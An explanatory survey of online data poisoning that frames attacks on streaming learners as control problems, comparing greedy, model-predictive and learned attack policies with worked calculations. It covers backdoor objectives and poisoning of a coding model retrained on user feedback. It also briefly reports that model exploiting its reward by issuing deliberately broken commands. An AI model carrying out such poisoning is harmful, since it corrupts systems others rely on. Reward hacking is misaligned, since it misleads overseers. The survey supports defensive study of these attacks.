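# Poisoning a data stream without knowing its future: model predictive control and learned attack policies

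## What can an attacker see and change when training data arrive one at a time?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a poisoned filter might let certain messages through, or a poisoned recommender might favour one seller's products. In most research, the attacker can tamper with a complete training set before training starts. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) still describes poisoning as primarily an offline vulnerability.

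Many deployed models keep learning after release from a stream of new data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains on customer feedback in real time. An attacker who tampers with such a stream must decide what to do with each item before the next one arrives. Each change also alters the model that later items will update, so the attacker has to plan ahead without knowing what those items will be. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One makes a new plan for the next several steps every time an item arrives. The other trains an attack policy beforehand by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Both need much more computation than an attack that looks only one step ahead, so they are worth using only if they work sufficiently better.

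### The learner

An online learner is a model whose parameters θ change by a fixed rule f whenever a data item z_t arrives:

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, z_t)

The simplest useful case is a running mean, which Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, take as their first example. Leaving out the defences they add to it, the rule is

θ_{t+1} = (1 − η)θ_t + ηz_t

where η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, each new estimate is nine tenths old estimate and one tenth new item. The influence of any single item then fades: ten updates later its weight has dropped from 0.1 to about 0.035.

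Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this kind of learner as an intrusion detector, a program that flags network traffic too far from the average of past traffic. If η shrinks as 1/n, where n counts all items so far, every item ends up with equal weight and the mean becomes steadily harder to move. Nelson and Joseph had already shown that the number of points an attacker must inject then grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the mean. But the detector learns online so that it can follow real changes in traffic, and to do that it must keep only a fixed number of points, which also makes it easier to poison. Kloft and Laskov found that against such a detector, the number of injected points needed grows only linearly with the distance, unless something else restrains the attacker.

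Online logistic regression is a little more complicated. Each item pairs a vector of features x with a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of θᵀx. One step of gradient descent gives

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η · yx / (1 + exp(yθᵀx))

When the model classifies an item correctly and with confidence, the denominator is very large and the item barely moves θ. An item that the model gets badly wrong moves θ by nearly ηyx. An attacker who changes x therefore changes both the direction and the size of the step, and the effect depends on the current θ.

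### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. Most later work builds on the one in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020), which has three parties. An environment draws each clean item z_t independently from a fixed probability distribution P. The attacker sees z_t and passes an item a_t to the learner in its place. The learner, or victim, then updates its model by the rule f.

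At time t this attacker knows the update rule f, the learner's current parameters θ_t, and every clean item up to and including z_t. The attacker may also have a batch of "pre-attack" data, collected from the same source before the attack began, but does not know the future items or P. The attacker can change only the current item, not earlier ones.

This attacker knows a lot about the learner but very little about the world. Kloft and Laskov justify the knowledge of the learner with an old rule of cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They add that someone who eavesdrops on the same traffic as the detector can reconstruct the detector's mean fairly well. The power to rewrite every item is harder to justify. Kloft and Laskov's own attacker can "append" but not "write", so it can send new data but can't change other people's. In the model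 of Bose and colleagues, the attacker's item reaches the learner with only a fixed probability ε at each step, which represents a small fraction of hostile users among many. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) instead limits how many training tasks the attacker may poison over time and how strongly. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change any item but penalize each change.

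### Three attackers, by what they know of the stream

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, described poisoning as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by a series of inputs. Poisoning a fixed dataset is then a degenerate control problem with a single step, in which the whole training set is one input and the learning algorithm turns it into a model. Poisoning a sequential learner is an ordinary control problem, where the model is the system's state and each training item is an input that changes it.

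The clairvoyant attacker, who poisons a sequential learner but knows the entire clean stream and its order in advance, falls between the two. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this attacker, who may alter at most K items. The learner's only defence is to pull any item outside a bounded region back into it, so that a single enormous outlier cannot wreck the model. The attacker has one of two goals. In the *semi-online* setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains on a stream once and then ships the result. In the *fully-online* setting, the attacker's objective is a sum over all the models produced along the way, which suits a tool such as a stock-price predictor that people use while it learns.

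Which items an attacker should alter depends on the attacker's goal. In experiments on streams of 400 items, attacks aimed at the final model mostly altered items near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly. When the rate fell quickly, they altered items at the start, because later items hardly changed the model. Attacks aimed at the whole run generally favoured early items, though on some image data they spread out more. An attack designed for fixed datasets, with its poisoned points inserted into the stream at random positions, did worse than the best attack that took order into account.

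Papers differ on what to call this setting. Bose and colleagues list Wang and Chaudhuri's attack as dynamic, while *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) holds that clairvoyance in effect reduces the online problem to an offline one. The second view is right about information, because an attacker who knows f and the whole stream can calculate every future state of the learner and gains nothing by waiting to observe it. The attacker's task is then a large optimisation over an ordered dataset. The clairvoyant attacker is still a useful benchmark, since an attacker who doesn't know the future can't be expected to do better.

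The attacker of Zhang and colleagues is the third kind, who has to act as the data arrive.

### What the attacker pays and what the attacker wants

Zhang and colleagues fold the attacker's aims into one number per step, the running cost:

running cost = perturbation cost + λ × nefarious cost

The perturbation cost measures how much the attacker changes z_t to produce a_t, usually as the squared size of the change. It stands in for effort and the risk of detection. The nefarious cost measures how far the learner still is from what the attacker wants, and the weight λ sets how much that distance matters to the attacker.

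In the first version of the paper, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, wrote down three goals in this form:

- **Reach a target model.** The nefarious cost is the distance ‖θ − θ†‖ between the learner's parameters and a model θ† of the attacker's choosing.
- **Move away from a good model.** The cost is −‖θ − θ̂‖, where θ̂ is a sound model that the attacker might estimate from pre-attack data. The minus sign rewards distance, in whatever direction.
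- **Fail on chosen examples.** The cost is the learner's own loss on an example z* that carries the label the attacker wants. It falls as the learner comes to accept that label.

The third goal is a backdoor, which should leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. The formula does not include this requirement, so it can only be met indirectly, through the penalty on large perturbations.

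The 2020 paper's general formula evaluates the nefarious cost at θ_t, the model before the update. In 2019, Zhang and Zhu had evaluated it at θ_{t+1}, because θ_t is already settled when the attacker acts. Summed over a long attack, the two conventions differ only by a constant and a slight rescaling of λ. But under the 2020 convention, an attacker who looks at a single step can't lower the nefarious cost by changing the current item, so the best move is to do nothing. The 2019 convention is therefore the sensible one for comparing short-sighted attacks with far-sighted ones.

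As an example, suppose the learner keeps a running mean with η = 0.1 and a starting estimate θ_0 = 0, the attacker's target is θ† = 1, λ = 1, and both costs are squared distances. The first clean item is 0. If the attacker leaves it alone, the estimate stays at 0 and the running cost is 0 + 1 = 1. If the attacker replaces it with 1, the perturbation cost is 1, the estimate moves to 0.1, and the remaining distance adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the running cost is 1.81. Over this step alone, the replacement is worse for the attacker than leaving the item unchanged.

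### The attack as a Markov decision process

Whether it really is a bad choice depends on its later effects. The standard model for such choices is a Markov decision process, in which each action carries an immediate penalty and also changes the situation for the next choice. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as follows.

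The **state** is the pair s_t = (θ_t, z_t). It includes θ_t because the update starts from θ_t, and z_t because the attacker incurs a penalty for deviating from z_t.

The **action** is the item a_t that the learner actually receives.

In the **transition** to the next state, the parameters become f(θ_t, a_t), which the attacker can compute exactly. The new clean item z_{t+1} is a fresh draw from P that the attacker cannot influence.

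The **discounted cost** is the sum of the running costs over an unlimited future, with the cost t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a cost 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same cost today.

A **policy** φ is a rule that gives an action a_t = φ(θ_t, z_t) for every state. The **value** of a state under a policy is the attacker's expected discounted cost when it starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. Because the value is a cost, a lower value is better for the attacker.

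In the running-mean example, suppose that every clean item is 0 and γ = 0.99. The policy of never interfering has a cost of 1 at each step and a value of 100. Replacing the first item with 1 and then never interfering again has a value of about 99.2. This replacement looked like a loss, but it lowers the value because the estimate stays a little closer to the target for many steps afterwards. The policy of adding 0.5 to every item does far better, with a value of about 55.

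The best possible value, V*, satisfies a recursive condition known as the Bellman equation:

V*(θ, z) = min over a of { g(θ, z, a) + γ · E[V*(f(θ, a), z′)] }

Here g is the running cost, and E is the average over the next clean item z′, drawn from P. An attacker who could solve this equation would have the optimal attack, which at each step minimises the current cost plus the discounted average cost of acting optimally from the next step on.

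### Why the attacker cannot solve it exactly

The attacker knows everything in that equation except P, and the average has no definite value without P. In the example, if the first clean item is 0 and the later ones are all 1, all 0 or all −1, the value of never interfering is about 5, 100 or 368, respectively. When the later items are all 1, the clean data bring the learner to the target unaided, so poisoning is mostly wasted effort. When they are all −1, the clean data always pull the learner away from the target. At time 0, an attacker with no pre-attack data sees the same state, (0, 0), in all three cases.

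How much the attacker needs to know about P depends on the learner. For a running mean with squared costs, the attacker can work out the best policy from the mean of P alone, a well-known property of linear systems with quadratic costs. For logistic regression, the mean is not enough. Margiotta and colleagues point out that even an attacker who knows the process that generates the data can find optimal solutions only in simple cases.

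Zhang and colleagues propose replacing P with an estimate built from the items seen so far, then solving the resulting substitute problem approximately, either by re-planning at each step or by reinforcement learning. The estimate improves as more items arrive, but its errors also weaken the attack.

### A model retrained on its users

Zhang and colleagues use online shops as their motivating example, where customers generate data continually and the model usually updates once a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a better-documented case, in which the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from live sessions, turns users' responses into a reward signal, updates the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version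 if the results are good, and can repeat the cycle as often as every five hours.

The basic form θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, z_t) still holds here if z_t stands for a whole cycle's worth of data, but most of the other assumptions fit less well. A user cannot rewrite the whole batch or read other people's sessions before deciding what to do, and has only limited control over their own share of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) model an ordinary user of a chatbot that learns from feedback. The user chooses the prompt and the up or down vote, but the model always writes the answer. They found that this was enough to plant false facts, though their attack mixes prepared examples into a training set and does not steer the model step by step.

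The update rule is private and can change. Cursor's tests can stop a bad update from reaching users, and its engineers changed the reward calculation after they noticed the model exploiting it, for instance by issuing deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Outsiders can see the model's answers but not its weights. Bose and colleagues still assume that the attacker can see everything about the learner, because they want to bound the worst case and because a determined attacker can sometimes infer hidden parameters from a model's answers. This is a good justification for proving that a defence works, but a weaker one for predicting what a real attacker would achieve.

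The assumption that P is fixed may be the least realistic. Cursor deliberately trains on sessions with the current version of the model, so the clean data depend on θ_t. If an attack changes how the model behaves, it changes what honest users do next, so the attacker can also influence the random part of the transition.

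## Why does minimising each step's cost achieve so little, and how far ahead is far enough?

An attacker who cannot predict the stream could ignore the future and minimise only the current step's running cost. Zhang and colleagues use this greedy attack as a baseline, and in their experiments it did little better than leaving the data alone. An example small enough to solve exactly shows why, and how many steps of planning are enough to fix the problem.

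### The greedy attack

When the clean item z_t arrives, the greedy attacker sends the learner

a_t = the value of a that minimises g(θ_t, z_t, a)

where g is the running cost. The attraction is that this requires no estimate of P and no forecast, only one small optimisation per item. Researchers in machine teaching, where a teacher picks a sequence of examples that will make a learner learn faster, had already used the same shortcut.

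This only works if the nefarious cost refers to the updated model, θ_{t+1}, and not to θ_t. In its experiments, the 2020 paper defines the cost for k-means, which sorts data into k clusters and tracks the centre of each, using the updated centres, but it defines the cost for logistic regression using θ_t. If the experiments used that cost as written, the greedy attack on logistic regression should have given exactly the same results as no attack. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that the greedy attack achieved a slightly lower cost than no attack on all ten of their datasets, five of which used logistic regression. They probably used the updated model throughout, and the rest of this discussion does the same.

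The choice between θ_t and θ_{t+1} matters less for longer plans. A plan of h steps that uses θ_t behaves like a plan of h − 1 steps that uses θ_{t+1}, with λ multiplied by γ, because its last perturbation cannot reduce any cost within the plan.

### A learner with a single number

Take the running mean again, with a slower learning rate than before. Suppose that every clean item equals the mean of the stream, and measure everything from that mean. Let x_t be how far the attacker has displaced the learner's estimate by time t, and u_t the amount the attacker adds to the current item. Then

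x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t + ηu_t

The displacement starts at 0, the attacker wants it to be 1, and the running cost is u_t² + λ(x_{t+1} − 1)². The settings η = 0.01, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99 come from Zhang and colleagues' k-means experiments. The results are this reference's own calculation, not published findings. Real items would scatter around the mean, which would raise the total cost for every attacker but would not change the average path of an attacker who plans as if future items will equal the mean.

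An attacker who does nothing pays 10 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1000.

For the greedy attacker, setting the derivative of the running cost to zero gives

u_t = λη(1 − (1 − η)x_t) / (1 + λη²)

The first perturbation is therefore about 0.1, which moves the estimate by only 0.001 because the new item has a weight of 1% in the running mean. Later perturbations are slightly smaller, and the estimate rises slowly until the clean data pull it back as fast as the attacker pushes it. That happens when u = x, at a displacement of λη/(1 + λη), or 9% of the way to the target. The greedy attack never gets further. Its total cost is 908, only 9% less than the cost of doing nothing.

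### Planning several steps by working backwards

A receding-horizon attacker plans h steps, carries out the first, and then plans again from the learner's new state. In this example, the attacker can find the best plan exactly by working backwards from the last step.

Let V_k(x) be the lowest possible cost of the next k steps when the displacement is x. With no steps left there is nothing to pay, so V_0 = 0. For longer plans,

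V_k(x) = min over u of { u² + λ(x′ − 1)² + γV_{k−1}(x′) }, where x′ = (1 − η)x + ηu

This is the Bellman equation with a limited number of steps. All the costs are quadratic, so the two terms that depend on x′ always add up to an expression of the form P_k x′² − 2Q_k x′ + a constant. The attacker only has to keep track of P_k and Q_k. For a one-step plan both equal λ, and each extra step updates them as follows:

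P_{k+1} = λ + γ(1 − η)²P_k / (1 + η²P_k)

Q_{k+1} = λ + γ(1 − η)Q_k / (1 + η²P_k)

The first line is a scalar Riccati equation, the standard tool for linear systems with quadratic costs. The term λ is the penalty for missing the target at the nearest step. The fraction accounts for the penalties from all later steps, reduced by the discount factor and by the learner's forgetting. Its denominator accounts for the fact that the attacker can make further changes later, so the present displacement matters a little less.

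The first perturbation of an h-step plan is

u = η(Q_h − (1 − η)P_h x) / (1 + η²P_h)

With h = 1 this is the greedy rule. An attacker who applies the formula at every step eventually holds the learner at a displacement of ηQ_h / (1 + ηP_h). As h grows, P_h rises from 10 towards 204 and Q_h from 10 towards 253, with these results:

| Steps in each plan | First perturbation | Where the learner settles (% of the way to the target) | Total discounted cost | Share of the possible saving |
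|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0% | 1000 | 0% |
| 1 (greedy) | 0.10 | 9% | 908 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 33% | 674 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 48% | 532 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 63% | 424 | 92% |
| 40 | 2.12 | 75% | 379 | 99% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 82% | 371 | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 2.48 | 83% | 371 | 100% |

The last column compares each saving with the largest available, a drop from 1000 to 371. Planning five steps ahead saves more than three times as much as the greedy attack, and extending the horizon from 40 steps to 80 adds about 1%.

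### Why a small change is worth more than it looks

The greedy attacker's mistake is to count only the first of a perturbation's many effects. Adding 1 to an item raises the estimate by η at once. One step later (1 − η) of that increase is still there, then (1 − η)², and so on. Each of these effects brings the learner closer to the target at a step the attacker cares about, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γ per step. Relative to the immediate effect, the total is

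1 + γ(1 − η) + γ²(1 − η)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − η))

which is about 50 with these settings. The greedy attacker pays the full price of the perturbation and counts a fiftieth of what it brings.

This sum also explains where the learner settles. Under the greedy attack, the perturbation balances the pull of the clean data when x = λη(1 − x). With an unlimited horizon, the right-hand side is 50 times larger, so x = 5.03(1 − x) and the learner settles at x = 0.83.

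If the attacker could change only one item, the best change would be about 4.9. With no limit on the horizon, the best first change is only 2.5, because the attacker's later changes will also bring the learner closer to the target, which leaves less for the first one to achieve. The first perturbation therefore need not be 50 times the greedy one.

The best attack therefore starts with a higher cost than the greedy attack (15.7 against 10.0 on the first step), and its cost stays higher until the twelfth item. Over time its perturbation shrinks from 2.5 to 0.83, just enough to hold the learner in place. Each step then has a cost of about 1, while the greedy attack's steps still have a cost above 8. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the planned attacks also made large changes early and smaller ones later, while the greedy attack changed every item slightly.

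A greedy attacker could also act more aggressively by raising λ in the one-step problem. A later section examines the calibrated greedy attack, which is based on this idea.

### What makes a horizon long enough

An effect k steps ahead matters in proportion to (γ(1 − η))^k, so how far ahead it is useful to plan depends on how fast the learner forgets and how heavily the attacker discounts the future.

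This weight halves about every 34 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.01, every 6 steps at 0.1 and every step at 0.5. The greedy attack improves as the weight shrinks faster. With λ and γ unchanged, it achieves 15% of the possible saving when η = 0.01, 79% when η = 0.1 and more than 99% when η = 0.5. Looking only one step ahead is therefore a bad strategy against slow learners, in which each item has a small effect that lasts a long time, but it can work well against fast ones.

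If the learner weights all past items equally, so that η shrinks as 1/n, the influence of old items hardly fades late in the stream. Then only the discount factor limits the useful horizon.

With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, a short plan is enough, but the attacker also moves the learner less far. Even with an unlimited horizon, the learner settles at 48% of the way to the target, whereas an attacker who did not discount would hold it at 91%. Most papers use a discount factor partly because it keeps an infinite sum finite. If the attacker cares about all steps equally, planning with γ = 0.99 makes the long-run cost per step about 7% higher than necessary, even with an unlimited horizon.

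In other control problems, too much discounting may make the system unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear systems, where the controller that is optimal for the discounted cost may not be a stabilising one. A running mean does not have this problem, because it drifts back to the clean data whenever the attacker stops.

A plan can work well without covering most of a perturbation's effects. Planning twenty steps ahead covers only a third of the effects' total weight but achieves 92% of the possible reduction in total cost. One reason is that the total cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a perturbation that is somewhat too small raises it only slightly. The attacker's later corrections also make today's choice matter less.

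For a nonlinear learner, the rate of forgetting depends on the data and on the current model. In logistic regression, the clean data pull the model back most strongly when its predicted probabilities are near one half. Even then, for uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, each step removes at most a fraction of about η/4 of a displacement in any direction. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total effect of a perturbation is therefore at least 80 times its immediate effect, compared with 50 times for the running mean. Forgetting slows further as the predicted probabilities move towards 0 or 1. Attacks on logistic regression should therefore need longer horizons than the table suggests. This fits the published tests, in which 20-step plans against logistic regression behaved like something between a greedy attack and a far-sighted one.

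### What control theory guarantees

The same question arises wherever engineers use model predictive control, and they have proved several general results about it. The results below assume that the controller's model is correct. When the model is wrong, a longer horizon can make the errors worse, as a later section explains.

Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, give a bound that applies to nonlinear systems. Suppose that the lowest possible cost over any plan of up to N steps is never more than C times the running cost of the current step. Then the extra cost of planning only N steps ahead, as a fraction of the best achievable cost, is at most

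(C − 1)^N / (C^(N−2) − (C − 1)^N)

provided that the denominator is positive. The condition says that the current step's cost has to be a reasonable guide to the future. If C is close to 1, a very short plan is enough. If C is large, the current cost reveals little about what is coming and the bound requires a long horizon.

One of Grüne and Rantzer's examples is a system that doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes, x′ = 2x + u, with a running cost of x² + u². Their bound guarantees a loss of at most 50% with a horizon of 12 steps, 10% with 16 and 1% with 23. They do not claim that these numbers are tight, and the actual losses are much smaller. Solving the example directly, as with the running mean above, gives a loss of 2.3% with three steps and 0.05% with four. Such bounds are more useful for showing what the required horizon depends on than for choosing one.

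Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, extend this kind of analysis to discounted costs. Their constant B, which plays a similar role to C, bounds the best total cost relative to the state-dependent part of the current cost. With a correct model, the loss from a finite horizon enters their bound as B²e^(−N/B), so the bound is only useful when N is greater than 2B ln B. For an inverted pendulum they estimate B at about 9.6, so the horizon must be at least 44 steps for the bound to be useful. A separate term, B(1 − γ), appears when the controller plans with discounting but the result is judged without it.

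Neither theorem applies directly to a poisoning attack, because both assume the controller can eventually bring the running cost to zero, which an attacker usually can't do. In the running-mean example, even the best attack has a running cost of about 1 per step for ever, since the attacker has to keep perturbing items to hold the learner away from the clean data. Grüne and Rantzer also treat systems that can only get close to zero cost, and show that the controller performs well until it gets that close.

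Grüne (2013), in *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints*, studies a case closer to the attacker's, in which the running cost measures an expense rather than the distance from some ideal state. The argument relies on the turnpike property. Over a long period, the best path goes quickly to a favourable steady state, stays close to it for most of the time and leaves only near the end, like a driver who uses a motorway for the middle of a journey. A receding-horizon controller carries out only the first action of each plan, so if the plans are long enough, it never carries out the final departure from the steady state. Grüne proves that, under suitable conditions, the controller's performance is then nearly optimal.

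In the running-mean example, the steady state is the displacement of 83%. In a run of 500 steps, Zhang and colleagues' clairvoyant attacker made only small perturbations after about step 480 and let the learner drift back, because too few steps remained for larger ones to be worthwhile. A short-sighted attacker is always near the end of its plan, so it behaves this way throughout the run.

With discounting, the turnpike property may hold only for some discount factors. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) gives conditions under which the property holds locally for an interval of discount factors. One end of that interval depends on how the system behaves far from the steady state, so someone attacking a nonlinear learner can't always rely on how the learner behaves near the target.

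For linear systems with quadratic costs, Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) give a sharper result in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*. They show that with a correct model, the loss falls exponentially as the horizon grows. It falls faster once the horizon exceeds the controllability index, the number of steps the controller needs to be able to move the system in every direction. This number is 1 for a running mean, however many coordinates the data have, because a single item can shift all of them at once. Their theorem concerns average costs without discounting, but the table follows the same pattern, with every 10 steps beyond the first 20 removing about 60% of the remaining loss.

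### Replacing a long horizon with a terminal value

A plan that stops after h steps treats everything later as free. The attacker can correct this by adding a terminal value, an estimate of the cost still to come from the state in which the plan ends:

cost of the plan = the h discounted running costs + γ^h × V̂(final state)

If V̂ equals the true optimal value V*, a plan of any length h, even h = 1, gives the best possible attack. This follows from applying the Bellman equation h times. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) points out that the discount factor must be the same within the plan, on the terminal value and in the definition of V*.

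The estimate of the terminal value doesn't have to be very accurate. In the running-mean example, a one-step plan with an estimate 20% too low has a cost of 379, the same as a 40-step plan without a terminal value. With an estimate 10% too low, the cost is 373. The best possible cost is 371, so halving the error cuts the loss from about 8 to about 2. For linear systems, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss is likewise proportional to the square of the error in the terminal value.

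Even a crude estimate can help a short plan. Suppose the attacker assumes that all interference will stop when the plan ends, and uses the cost of leaving the learner alone as V̂. The table below compares this with plans that have no terminal value:

| Steps in each plan | Cost with no terminal value | Cost when V̂ assumes the attack then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 908 | 538 |
| 5 | 674 | 490 |
| 10 | 532 | 449 |
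| 20 | 424 | 405 |

Planning one step ahead, this attacker does about as well as one who plans ten steps without a terminal value. The remaining loss comes from overshooting the target. The attacker makes each perturbation large because it expects that perturbation to be the last, so the learner ends up at 115% of the target displacement. Longer plans reduce the overshoot because they account for more of the attacker's later perturbations.

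Another advantage of this V̂ is that it is the true cost of something the attacker could do, so a plan that uses it can never turn out worse than doing nothing. Grüne and Rantzer prove a related result for undiscounted costs. If the terminal cost satisfies a similar condition, the loss is at most the largest gap between the terminal cost and the true optimal value, within the region where the condition holds.

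Research on reinforcement learning has produced more general bounds. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) shows that if the terminal value is wrong by at most ε in any state, the loss from planning H steps is at most

2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

This formula, like the control-theory bounds, is cautious. With no terminal value, ε in the running-mean example is at least 371, the full optimal cost from the starting point. The formula then requires more than 500 steps to guarantee a loss below 1%, although 50 are enough in practice. It accounts for the discount factor but not for the learner's forgetting, which makes distant steps matter much less. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing H-step plans with one-step plans. Looking H steps ahead reduces the effect of errors in the value estimate by a factor of at least γ^(H−1), but makes the result depend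 on the accuracy of the model used for planning. Longer plans are therefore worthwhile when the value estimate is less reliable than the model.

For the running mean, the attacker can get the exact terminal value from the Riccati equation. Most learners have no such formula, so the attacker would have to learn an approximation beforehand. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate this value for control problems and uses the estimate at the end of short plans. The truck study uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. According to that study, the quality of the terminal cost matters more than the length of the horizon.

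An attacker could combine planning and learning in the same way, though this would require some computation before the attack starts. Zhang and colleagues used the two separately. Their planning attack has no terminal value, so it ignores everything after step h and depends entirely on having a long enough horizon.

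## How does an attacker re-plan at every step without knowing the coming data?

The planning attack by Zhang and colleagues applies model predictive control (MPC), the receding-horizon method described in the previous section. Engineers developed MPC to run oil refineries.

*Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) traces the method to Charles Cutler, who proposed an early version in 1969 for a doctorate at the University of Houston. He got the chance to test it in 1973, when a strike left staff running Shell's New Orleans refinery. Cutler managed the catalytic cracking department, so he needed nobody's permission, and he wrote the program while locked in the refinery for three or four months. Most of the world's larger refineries still use this version extensively. According to *Teaching model predictive control*, the method has since spread to power systems, robotics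 and aerospace.

Cutler's proposal required the controller to use feedback to correct for outside disturbances and errors in its predictions. An attacker also needs feedback, because nobody can predict the individual items in a random data stream.

### The attack step by step

At time t, the attacker sees the learner's parameters θ_t and the clean item z_t, and then does the following:

1. Add z_t to the collection of clean items seen so far, including any pre-attack data. This collection defines the surrogate distribution P̂_t, in which every stored item is equally likely.
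2. Draw h − 1 items at random from the collection, putting each one back before the next draw. These stand in for the unknown items z_{t+1}, …, z_{t+h−1}.
3. Find the h poisoned items a_t, …, a_{t+h−1} that would give the lowest total cost if the sampled items really were the future.
4. Send a_t to the learner and discard the rest of the plan.
5. Observe the new parameters and the next clean item, and return to step 1.

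The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise over a_t, …, a_{t+h−1}: Σ γ^(τ−t) g(θ_τ, z_τ, a_τ), summed from τ = t to t + h − 1

subject to

- θ_{τ+1} = f(θ_τ, a_τ) at every step of the plan
- θ_t fixed at the learner's current parameters
- z_t fixed at the item that has just arrived, and the later z's fixed at the sampled items

The first constraint requires the model in the plan to change only as the learner would update it. Without it, the attacker could assume that the model jumps to the target. Limits on what counts as a valid item, such as a range for pixel values, would be further constraints.

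In the 2019 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write the whole sequence, including z_t, as a draw from P̂_t, but the attacker already has z_t and needs to sample only the later items.

### What the plan gets wrong

The problem above differs from the Bellman equation in five ways, each of which can make the attack worse.

The attacker samples possible futures from past data instead of from P. An attacker without pre-attack data has only one item at the first step, so every sampled future is that item repeated h − 1 times. Even at later steps, the sampled futures can't contain a kind of item that hasn't yet appeared, and they don't reflect any trend in the stream. A later section covers how much such errors can weaken the attack.

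The plan also stops after h steps. As the previous section showed, this makes the attacker undervalue perturbations with lasting effects.

The third difference is that the attacker plans for one sampled future, whereas the Bellman equation averages over all of them. This matters most for irreversible decisions. Suppose the attacker needs an item with value 1 to reach the learner today or tomorrow, and the penalty for changing an item is the square of the change. Today's clean item is 0, so substituting a 1 carries a penalty of 1. Tomorrow's clean item will be 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the penalty for waiting will be 0 or 4, with an average of 2. The attacker should therefore act today. But an attacker who samples one future will draw a 1 half the time, expect no penalty tomorrow, and wait.

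The fourth is that the plan is a fixed sequence of items, whereas a policy can react to the clean items that actually arrive. With only one sampled future, this makes no further difference because a policy would have nothing to react to. The plan is too optimistic because it is computed as if the sampled items were known in advance. If the attacker instead chose one sequence to suit many sampled futures, the plan would be too pessimistic because it would not account for the attacker seeing each item before changing it.

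A plan could avoid both errors by branching, with a separate response for every item that might arrive. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) solve a small control problem this way in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*. The random disturbance in their problem takes one of two values at each of ten steps, which gives 1,024 possible futures. An 80-step plan with two possible items at each unknown step would have more than 10^23 futures.

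Finally, the solver may find only a local optimum, a plan that no small change can improve even though a very different plan would be better. For example, suppose an online logistic regression model with one feature has θ = 2, the attacker wants to lower θ, and the next item has x = 3 and y = +1. The model already classifies this item with confidence, so training on it barely changes θ. Reducing x slightly makes the model less confident, and the update then raises θ by more than before. A solver that starts from the clean item and tries small changes therefore finds that reducing x makes the attack worse. But if x were changed to −3, the model would get the item badly wrong, and the update would lower θ by almost 3η. If lowering θ matters enough to the attacker to justify such a large change, the solver has missed the better attack. Starting the search from several points makes this less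 likely but can't rule it out.

### Why one sampled future can be enough

The attacker could average over several sampled futures, but Zhang and colleagues remark in the 2019 version that one was enough in practice. They give no figures to support this, though the running-mean example suggests why it is plausible.

If the attacker knows the distribution and plans with no limit on the horizon, sampling is the only source of error. With the settings of the previous section (η = 0.01, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99) and clean items that have a standard deviation of 1, sampling changes each perturbation by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.07. This is small compared with the first perturbation, which is about 2.5, because each sampled item has a weight of only 1% in the learner's estimate and sampled items above and below the mean largely cancel out.

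Without scatter, the best attack has a total cost of 371. The scatter adds a little to this, depending on how the attacker plans:

| How the attacker plans | Cost added by the scatter |
|---|---|
| Knows the real future | 1.5 |
| Assumes average items, re-plans at every step | 2.0 |
| Samples one future, re-plans at every step | 2.5 |
| Assumes average items, plans once and never revises | 3.4 |
| Samples one future, plans once and never revises | 5.2 |

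The second row shows the best possible result for this learner without knowing the future. Sampling one future adds about 0.5 to that if the attacker re-plans, and about 3.2 if the attacker sticks to the original plan. Averaging over m sampled futures would divide the 0.5 by m, so a second or third sample would help little.

Re-planning helps for two reasons. The attacker observes the learner's true parameters before each new plan, so errors in earlier predictions don't build up. The attacker also draws new possible future items for each plan. If the items drawn for one plan are unusually high, one perturbation will be slightly too small, but the next is as likely to be too large as too small.

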